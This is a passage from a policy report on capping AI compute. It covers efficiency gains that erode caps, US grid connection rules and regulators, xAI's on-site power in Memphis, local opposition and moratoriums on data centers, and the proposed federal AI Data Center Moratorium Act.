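Consumer hardware could become a gap in a compute cap. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would not restrict it unless production was on track to roughly double. Governments might then have to introduce tradable production permits, have consumer chips redesigned so that they can't be used to train AI, or both.

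### How better algorithms and chips erode a cap

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* divides growth in effective compute into better software, better chips and more chips. A cap on any one of these does not limit growth from the other two.

Software progress matters most for a limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement per year, while *Keep the Future Human* gives 2.5 times a year, based on research on image recognition. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

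The table projects the hardware growth rates given earlier three years ahead. Compute per megawatt grows 40 percent a year, and the total stock of compute grows 3.3 times a year, much faster than the 2.25 times that AI 2027 forecast in 2025. In every case in the table, software improves threefold a year.

| Cap, held fixed for three years | Growth in hardware compute | Growth in effective compute |
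|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP or cluster speed | None | 27 times |
| Power, or no new construction | 2.7 times | 74 times |
| Chip production held at its 2025 level | 3 times | 81 times |
| No cap | 36 times | 970 times |

The first row is for a single run or cluster, the second for existing sites, and the last two for the world's stock. The second row assumes that owners replace every chip as soon as a better one appears, but servers last about six years, so real growth would be slower. The third row starts from the end of 2025, when two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old, and adds the same amount each year.

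By this estimate, a growth cap that held chip production at its 2025 level would leave the world with less than a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have after three years. But even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute would let developers build much better models as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would match Grok 4 in less than six years.

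Better chips do not raise the speed that a speed limit permits, but they allow a smaller cluster to reach it. With the chips at Colossus 2, a cluster needs about 4 MW to reach the 10^19 limit in *A Narrow Path*. After three more years of efficiency gains, it would need about 1.6 MW. Both amounts are below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

The software rate is the least certain number in the projection. It comes from a period when researchers had more compute to experiment with every year, and a cap might slow them down. If software improved by only 1.5 times a year, a fixed training limit would allow a gain of 3.4 times over three years instead of 27. But Scher and colleagues warn that AI could also speed up the search for better algorithms. Software may also be far from any physical limit. Forethought estimates that about 12 factors of ten of improvement remain,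 and that a human learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. If that is right, even the strictest of the four limits would not rule out human-level AI in principle.

### What the authors propose in response

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly and have the power to do so quickly. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's compute thresholds in a similar way, without the full approval of Parliament. To choose a new level, the panel would run a broad set of capability tests. If a model matched the previous best result with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. This would help the threshold keep up with steady gains in efficiency, but the panel would learn of a sudden jump only after someone had trained the model. The panel would also have to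 keep lowering the threshold until it applied to clusters that nobody can find.

Scher and colleagues would instead use research restrictions to stop the improvement itself. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat anything new as a sign of forbidden research. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. If the restrictions worked, the limit could hold for the decades that they think a halt may have to last. Otherwise, widespread consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

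*Keep the Future Human* makes both its limits adjustable but accepts that compute may eventually stop being a useful measure. Governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. Aguirre values the caps mainly as a way to gain time.

Plan A, published in July 2026, also treats time as limited. One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China set a ceiling on the capabilities of AI models rather than a fixed FLOP limit. They raise the ceiling at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. *Introducing Plan A* argues that stopping technical progress entirely could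 require authoritarian measures, so the two countries should get what they need from the deal before dangerous training becomes possible on a university laboratory's hardware.

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The first estimate is optimistic compared with the public evidence. At the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of the world's chips would have been about 300,000 H100e, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators using sales records to leave around a million unaccounted for.

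A cap on capabilities avoids the problem that a fixed amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. But it requires regulators to measure what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute as their trigger because tests of dangerous capabilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

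## Grid connection and utility regulation as a point of control

A cap on power would build on decisions that American officials already make. A data center cannot draw electricity from the public grid until a utility agrees to connect it, and state and federal regulators set the terms. In principle, these utilities and regulators could delay large AI sites, limit their size or switch them off. But their job is to keep electricity reliable and fairly priced, and none has a mandate to consider what customers use their computers for.

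### A one-gigawatt request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW in Ohio. The local utility owns the wires, and the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio regulates what the utility charges customers. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market in Ohio and 12 other states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM.

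| Step | What happens | Who decides | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer states the location, power and ramp-up schedule, shows that it controls the land, and pays a deposit | Utility | Tariff approved by the state commission |
| Grid studies | Engineers simulate whether the network can carry the load, even after a line or power plant fails | Utility, with PJM for regional effects | Federal reliability standards, PJM's planning rules |
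| Queue | The utility chooses which requests to study and build for first | Utility | State-approved tariff |
| Upgrades | The utility builds substations and lines | Utility and PJM plan them, a state board approves major routes, and FERC regulates transmission charges | State siting law, Federal Power Act |
| Supply contract | The developer buys electricity | Utility or a competing supplier | State retail law, with FERC overseeing the wholesale market |
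| Tariff | The tariff sets prices, minimum payments and exit fees | State commission | State law on fair rates |
| Energization | The utility tests the equipment and switches the site on in stages | Utility | Connection agreement, reliability standards |

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the states and the federal government. It gives FERC jurisdiction over interstate transmission and wholesale sales but not over retail sales, according to a June proposal on data centers by PJM (2026). A data center usually buys its power at retail, so its rates and terms of service are mostly up to the state, even if its demand strains a grid that 13 states share.

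State law also generally requires a utility to serve any customer in its territory that accepts the tariff. A utility can therefore delay a developer much more easily than it can refuse one. In Northern Virginia, the wait can be as long as seven years.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. According to RTO Insider, the monitor wanted a queue that would keep data centers offline until there were enough power plants and transmission lines. The queue would have been the closest thing in the region to an automatic limit on data center construction. FERC unanimously denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown PJM's existing rules to be unjust or unreasonable, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).

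### The federal push for faster connections

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule on connecting electricity users of 20 MW or more. The proposal would standardize studies and deposits, penalize users for withdrawing a request, and require large users to pay for all the network upgrades they need. It raised doubts about FERC's authority because the commission had historically declined to regulate such connections, as the law firm Foley explains in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

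FERC chose a narrower approach. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large users or propose better ones within 60 days. FERC asked them to address five matters:

- how they handle applications and studies
- how they prevent other customers from paying a large user's costs
- how they treat users with generators on site
- what service they offer to users that can reduce their demand
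- how they study power plants built near large users

FERC promised in the orders not to disrupt existing deals, and the orders themselves did not change any rules. FERC also left Wright's proposal open and could still act on it in regions without a grid operator, according to the law firm White & Case.

The operators filed their main proposals on November 16, which fits the 90-day extension FERC had offered. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own power supply, and clearer costs. Interested parties have 30 days to respond, so a final decision before mid-December is unlikely.

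All of this is meant to connect data centers sooner. FERC's announcement in June listed "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" among the benefits. An advocate of limits would be asking FERC to slow down construction that it is trying to speed up.

### PJM's failed attempt to make data centers interruptible

PJM has the strongest practical reason to restrain data centers. It expects about 70 GW of new demand from large users by 2038 and has lost about 15 GW of power plants since 2022. In its last two capacity auctions, where it pays power plants to be available in a future year, PJM bought significantly less capacity than it needed for reliability, according to its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

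PJM's January plan let new large users either bring their own generation and connect faster, or accept that PJM might cut their supply early in a shortage (PJM, 2026). In June, PJM's staff proposed replacing the mandatory cuts with a public registry of large users. They expected a long legal fight over PJM's authority and wanted states to decide which customers to cut first.

The board restored the mandatory version in July. Starting in June 2027, utilities would have had to put new large users without enough supply of their own on interruptible service. PJM would have reduced their grid supply before taking emergency measures that affected other customers, and utilities would have compensated them.

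FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. It found that the proposed power cuts intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail sales "to the states alone" (The Hill, quoted in SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

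This is a bad precedent for using grid rules to restrain AI. PJM wanted to interrupt data centers only during shortages, to maintain power for 67 million people, and reliability is a recognized purpose under electricity law. A grid operator that tried to cut data centers off for months because of AI risk would have a much weaker case.

PJM's changes to how it tracks very large users, including the registry, will still go ahead, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026). *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that the July version of the registry covered new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and recorded their location, service area and power supply. The staff's June design would also have published the size and start date of each connection.

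PJM had also planned a special auction for new power supply, to begin on September 30, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The Energy Department then urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

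### Texas, Ohio and the White House pledge

Texas could go further because its main grid operator, ERCOT, is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new connections of 75 MW or more. It requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, provide financial security, and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere. The study fee is tiny compared with the cost of buildings and chips, roughly $24 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, so the disclosure and financial security requirements probably do more to discourage speculative requests.

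The law's disconnection provisions are the closest existing American model for switching off AI sites. Large users that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts. Data centers that connected earlier are exempt, and the exemption probably covers Stargate Abilene's original grid connection. At an earlier stage of an emergency, ERCOT can tell a site with enough backup generation to run its generators or reduce its demand. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large users to reduce their demand.

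Ohio relies on minimum payments. Its largest utility, AEP Ohio, stopped accepting new data center requests in 2023 because it already had more than it could serve. In July 2025 the state commission approved a special tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. They must also prove that they can afford these payments and pay an exit fee if they cancel. A 1 GW data center would therefore pay for at least 850 MW once it reached its full contracted capacity, even if a government had ordered it to shut down.

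The tariff quickly cut AEP Ohio's list of connection requests from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Other states have adopted similar tariffs, and Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that they are spreading.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge applies the same principle nationwide, but only as a promise. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that they committed to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades. PJM's June proposal quotes a commitment to pay for this infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not." The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes the pledge as industry self-commitment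 in place of new statutory mandates.

The pledge has no megawatt threshold or penalty that a regulator could enforce. States can make it binding by writing its terms into their tariffs. If they do, a company that idled a data center under a pause would keep paying for the power lines, which would protect households but make the company more likely to resist the pause.

| Rule | Threshold | Main requirement | Status |
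|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department proposal | 20 MW | Standard studies and full payment for network upgrades | Not adopted as a national rule |
| AEP Ohio tariff | 25 MW | Payment for at least 85% of reserved capacity | Approved July 2025 |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | Basic information about each large user | Changes to tracking go ahead |
| PJM interruptible service | 50 MW | Supply cuts for new users without enough generation | Rejected October 2026 |
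| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | $100,000 study fee and equipment for disconnection | Law since June 2025 |

### What the connection process could offer a compute regulator

Grid connection records could give a regulator more warning than satellite images, which show nothing until workers start clearing land. At Abilene, clearing began 16 months before the first building started up. A developer that needs a new substation and power lines has to tell the utility the project's location, size and preferred start date much earlier, sometimes years before construction.

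The thresholds are low enough to be useful for some caps. At roughly a kilowatt per H100e, a 50 MW site could hold about 50,000 H100e. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, such a site would take nearly eight months to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path*, so PJM's registry would include almost any single site that could break that rule quickly. But a 50 MW site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. A company could also stay below the threshold by using several smaller sites, or possibly several connections at one site, since the June design applied the threshold to each connection point.

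The records also include many projects that nobody will build. Developers often request power in several places and choose the site that can get it first. By the end of 2025, ERCOT had received requests for more than 200 GW, over twice its record peak demand. Forecasts can also change quickly. The target for PJM's planned auction may fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities lowered their forecasts of large-user demand, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

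The Energy Department has asked PJM to keep a continuous record of whether projects start on time, slip, shrink or get canceled, as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department wants the record so that the right customers pay for new power plants, but a compute regulator could also use it to compare construction with declared plans. The regulator would still have to find out who owned the chips and who was using them.

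Utilities can physically enforce a shutdown order. Under its June proposal, the grid operator PJM would tell utilities how many megawatts to cut in each zone, and the utilities would have ten minutes to do it. PJM would not give orders to data centers directly. Part of the chain of command that a power cap would need therefore already exists, at least for customers who have agreed to participate.

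However, these arrangements are designed for short emergencies, and they measure electricity taken from the grid, so a data center can comply by starting its own generators without stopping any of its computers. A compute cap would have to require the owner to reduce the computing itself for months.

Cutting off many large data centers at once could also destabilize the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power within seconds. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, about as much as one of today's largest sites uses, and operators had to reduce generation to keep the voltage within limits. A government that wanted to shut down several gigawatt campuses would need to stagger the cuts and warn grid operators beforehand.

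### The law a power-based compute cap would need

FERC and the state commissions can refuse or change a rate, a rule or a connection on grounds of cost, fairness and reliability. Those grounds could justify delaying a particular data center, but a developer that resolved the regulator's objection would be entitled to proceed. A regulator whose hidden reason for refusal was AI risk would invite a lawsuit and probably lose it.

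The Energy Secretary's emergency powers are also poorly suited to limiting compute. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary issue temporary orders about generating and delivering electricity in emergencies. In January 2026, the Energy Department used it during a winter storm to let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers. The section deals with threats to the electricity supply, so using it to impose a long ban on AI training would be legally risky.

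A national cap would therefore need an act of Congress. The simplest version would require a federal license to operate AI computing above a stated size and prohibit utilities from supplying power to a site that lacked the required license. Congress could assign licensing to an agency with AI expertise and limit FERC and the grid operators to advising on safe disconnection.

American law already separates safety from economic questions for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor is safe enough to operate, while states can decide whether they need its electricity and what customers should pay for it. The law could likewise require a data center to have both a compute license and an ordinary grid connection, and FERC would not have to judge the danger of an AI model.

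The statute would have to override utilities' duty to serve unlicensed sites and any contracts the utilities had already signed. It would also need to authorize disconnections that last as long as the violation does, with an appeal process fast enough to be useful. Electricity use cannot be metered separately for training and inference, so unless Congress was willing to restrict both, the license would have to specify how inspectors check what the chips are doing.

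Congress could impose these duties directly on utilities and data center owners under its power to regulate interstate commerce. It could not order state commissions to enforce the cap, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not commandeer state officials. States could choose to enforce it or pass similar laws of their own, but a company limited in only one state could build in another.

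A reporting law would be easier to pass and still be useful. Congress could require utilities to tell a federal AI office about every connection request above 20 MW and every change to its size or schedule. This would give the office years to prepare a more complete inventory of sites, though it would not stop construction.

### How Memphis got around the wait for power

A license tied only to the grid connection would miss sites that generate their own electricity. SpaceXAI's first data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, shows how quickly a company can get around the usual process. The company, then called xAI, took over an empty factory with only a small grid supply, brought in gas turbines, and started training models there in July 2024.

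Memphis gets its electricity from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whose board must approve any customer that wants more than 100 MW. By the time the board approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024, the company had been training models for about four months. The vote still affected how much cheap, reliable grid power the site would get, but TVA could no longer decide whether the site should open.

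The turbines needed separate permission under the Clean Air Act, which generally requires permits for large sources of pollution. County officials, however, treated the first turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. In spring 2025, campaigners photographed 35 turbines at the site. In July, the county issued a permit for 15 permanent ones, with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The company had already built and used a large computing cluster by then.

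SpaceXAI repeated the approach for Colossus 2, putting the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State officials initially let the company run temporary turbines without the usual permits. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency clarified that portable turbines are not automatically exempt from permitting. Two months later, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines, enough for about 1.2 GW. On-site gas can therefore supply a cluster at the top of the ranking, but a regulator still had to approve the permanent plant.

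Batteries and flexible demand also weaken utilities' control. Colossus 1 has Tesla batteries rated at about 150 MW, which can smooth sudden changes in demand and keep the computers running through a short power interruption. A data center that can rely on batteries or pause some of its work can accept a less reliable connection and open before the utility finishes all the upgrades. Foley explains that the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, offers such a service for up to seven years. The grid operator then has less reason to make a developer wait, but it can more easily interrupt the site's power once it opens.

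FERC has started to bring on-site generation back into grid planning. In December 2025, it found PJM's rules on behind-the-meter generation no longer reasonable, partly because PJM did not fully count the demand these generators served when it planned for reliability (Sidley, *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, 2026). The following June, FERC accepted some of the changes PJM proposed in response and rejected others, according to National Law Review. These rules apply to sites that use the grid, so a data center with no grid connection could avoid them.

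Even an off-grid site usually needs several permits. Gas turbines need air permits, with stricter conditions for larger sources of pollution, and buildings need local approval. Many states also require permission to build a large power plant. FERC has to approve new interstate gas pipelines, while state agencies control many shorter ones. New Mexico, for example, twice refused the route of one such pipeline for Project Jupiter. Congress could also give a regulator the power to order a site's gas supplier to stop deliveries.

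These permits make it hard to build a gigawatt site in secret, but they divide control among officials who may not talk to each other. In Memphis, a county health department, the local utility, Mississippi's environmental agency and TVA each oversaw part of the power supply, but none was responsible for the size of the cluster. A compute license that applied to electricity from any source would close this gap.

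### China and the Gulf states

China can build power plants and transmission lines faster than the United States, and its AI companies are much shorter of chips than of electricity. Limiting grid connections would therefore be a less natural way to slow the buildout there, but the government would face fewer legal obstacles to doing so. State-owned companies run the grid, and central planners have considerable influence over where data centers go.

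China also reviews projects far below PJM's 50 MW threshold. National rules from 2023 require an energy review for new projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of about 570 kW, roughly enough to run 570 H100e. The review checks energy use and efficiency, not AI risk, but Beijing could add a compute limit to this approval process.

Chinese officials already use electricity prices to influence AI companies' choices. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments had cut power bills by up to half for some large data centers, but only if the centers used Chinese chips. The subsidies support domestic chipmakers and encourage construction. The same governments could charge more for electricity used for computing above a cap, although provinces competing for investment might be reluctant to enforce the cap.

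Officials in the UAE can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and the government could also order a utility to stop supplying a site. An American regulator could not order a utility to stop supplying Stargate UAE.

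## Local opposition and moratoriums on data centers

A developer that has found power for a data center still needs permission to build it, and in the United States that decision usually belongs to a town or county. Since 2025, hundreds of local groups have pressed officials to refuse. They have stopped some projects and delayed many more, and in 2026 they took their campaigns to state legislatures, Congress and the November ballot. Most of these groups are worried about things other than superintelligence, but their campaigns could still limit compute if developers can't build elsewhere.

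### What residents object to

The opposition is mostly about local concerns, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the two years to March 2025. The most common concerns are higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. Projects that include their own power plants tend to attract additional opponents, so developers who build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection may find it harder to get local approval.

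Residents expect to pay for the new power lines and substations. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," said Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in a Fortune (2026) article about a proposed data center in Wake County, North Carolina. Tax breaks also cause resentment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion, and quotes an organizer in El Paso who contrasts such subsidies with school closures.

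Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and this secrecy makes local opposition worse. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some states have restricted the practice. Some people also object to AI itself. On October 5, protesters gathered before a council hearing outside New York's City Hall to oppose both AI and data centers.

Some politicians in both parties oppose data centers. Data Center Watch reviewed public statements by elected officials in districts where companies were considering projects above 50 MW. Of the officials who had publicly opposed a project, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Most large projects are in Republican states, so these figures don't show which party is more hostile. Republicans more often cited tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often cited the environment.

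A survey cited in Data Center Watch's first report found that most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. In late 2025, nearly half of Americans polled by Ipsos did not want one nearby, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. In a 2026 poll covered by TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, 59 percent opposed AI data centers "being built in their community". Opposition may have grown between the Ipsos poll and the 2026 poll, but the 2026 question was specifically about AI data centers, which could account for some of the difference.

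### How opponents stop a project

Many large data centers need land that is not zoned for them, which gives a council or planning board a vote. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents objected to a $1.5 billion project, and in October 2024 the town removed data centers from its permitted zoning uses. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data center, and the new board canceled it. In Warrenton, Virginia, residents voted out every council member who had backed an Amazon project.

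Lawsuits can help stop a project even when opponents don't win them quickly. Two developers planned the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway campus on 2,100 acres next to a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. In October 2024, a judge dismissed one challenge to the rezoning, but the plaintiffs appealed. S&P Global reports that one of the developers, QTS, abandoned the project in July 2026 after more protests and litigation. State lawmakers can also make a site less attractive by withdrawing tax breaks. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* says this contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota.

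Developers sometimes build despite a local vote against the project. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. The data center is now one of Stargate's sites.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed versions of its reports. Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They count a project as blocked if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. They count it as delayed if its original timeline has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause may be a lawsuit, a temporary permit denial, a longer review or local pressure to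 change the plans. The definition sets no minimum delay, so a one-month delay can count the same as a three-year delay.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 20 | $98bn | 188 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | At least $156bn | 396 |
| Q1 2026 | At least 75 | About $130bn | 833 |
| Q2 2026 | 45 | $68bn | 843 |

The annual figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives it as $152 billion. The first-quarter figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the second-quarter results and says the affected projects made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026 and then almost stopped growing, perhaps because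 49 states already had at least one.

The dollar totals are much larger than the value of the projects that opponents have stopped. In the first report, $46 billion of the $64 billion total was only delayed. A single project near Phoenix accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion that was blocked. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the original as blocked because it treats a new proposal at a different location as a separate project. It also warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since utilities, infrastructure and the market affect them too.

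Counts of cancellations are less ambiguous. The research service Heatmap Pro found two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

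The 25 data center projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* cites analysts who counted at least 16 GW planned for 2026, nearly three times the 2025 level. If those figures are right, the whole world added between 5 and 6 GW in 2025, close to the capacity of the canceled projects. But those projects would have opened over many years, and some developers would have dropped theirs anyway.

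Construction has meanwhile kept setting records. Data center capacity in the main North American markets grew by about 2.7 GW, or a third, to 10.9 GW in the year to mid-2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*. Another 7.5 GW was under construction. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that construction starts were still rising. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 had an announced value of about $198 billion, to be spent over several years, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent around $300 billion in those six months.

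### The moratoriums of 2026

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centers. The order stops the state's environmental agency from reviewing incomplete permit applications to build or expand data centers that can use 50 MW or more, as Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains. It does not close existing sites, and developers that had already completed their applications can continue. It exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education.

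Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date. It lasts until another agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air quality and nearby communities. State lawmakers had passed a broader bill in June, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) cites figures from the order showing that developers had requested nearly 12 GW of grid connections in the state by May, including more than 8 GW in 2025 alone.

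Maine was nearly the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Data Center Watch reports that it came within one House vote of a statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay construction. Six of those bills had failed, not counting the one Mills vetoed.

Many local governments have acted before any developer applied, partly to give themselves time to write rules. Superior, Wisconsin, did so after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota.

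| Place | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Until the study is finished, about a year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | New construction | 18 months from June 30 |
| Superior, Wisconsin | Data center development | One year from June 16 |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Data center development | Six months from August 3 |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Data center development | Through 2031 |

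Among larger cities, Seattle adopted a one-year pause and Cleveland adopted a temporary pause on new standalone data centers. One Kentucky county has banned data centers permanently.

Texas may matter more than any of these places because it has more of the AI sites that Epoch AI tracks than any other state. In the summer, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. Such a pause would presumably not stop campuses that generate their own power, like the Stargate site in Shackelford County. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a full moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

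In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Some measures imposed bans or moratoriums, and others restricted where companies could build. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in the industry's favor. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also cites pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years.

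These results come from places where data centers were already controversial enough to reach the ballot, so they don't show that voters elsewhere would vote the same way.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide, including projects already under way. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Senate text, covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kW to a single rack. Adjacent or connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

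Most construction caps let operators replace old chips with better ones. The ban on upgrades would close this loophole. The bill defines a data center to include equipment and server racks, so installing new chips would probably count as an upgrade.

The moratorium would end only when Congress passed legislation that explicitly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
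- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- affected communities can approve or reject a new data center
- the projects create union jobs

The bill would also prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The United States has not passed those laws, so the ban would initially apply to almost every country. The Energy Department could inspect data centers and would publish quarterly reports on each one's power, water, emissions, noise, financing and jobs. The reports would not cover the number of chips or what their owners use them for.

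Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in late June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That is far too few to pass it, and if the bill does not pass before the next Congress convenes in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the bill differs from a safety pause

Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings cite the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the later call for a prohibition on superintelligence. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

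The bill's operative sections would do much less about that danger. They would limit how much new compute companies could install in the United States, but not how companies use the compute they already have. Colossus 2 alone could still perform dozens of training runs a year at the limit in *A Narrow Path*. The required safety review would apply only to products before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without review. The MIRI draft takes almost the opposite approach. It prohibits large training runs but lets owners keep serving existing models.

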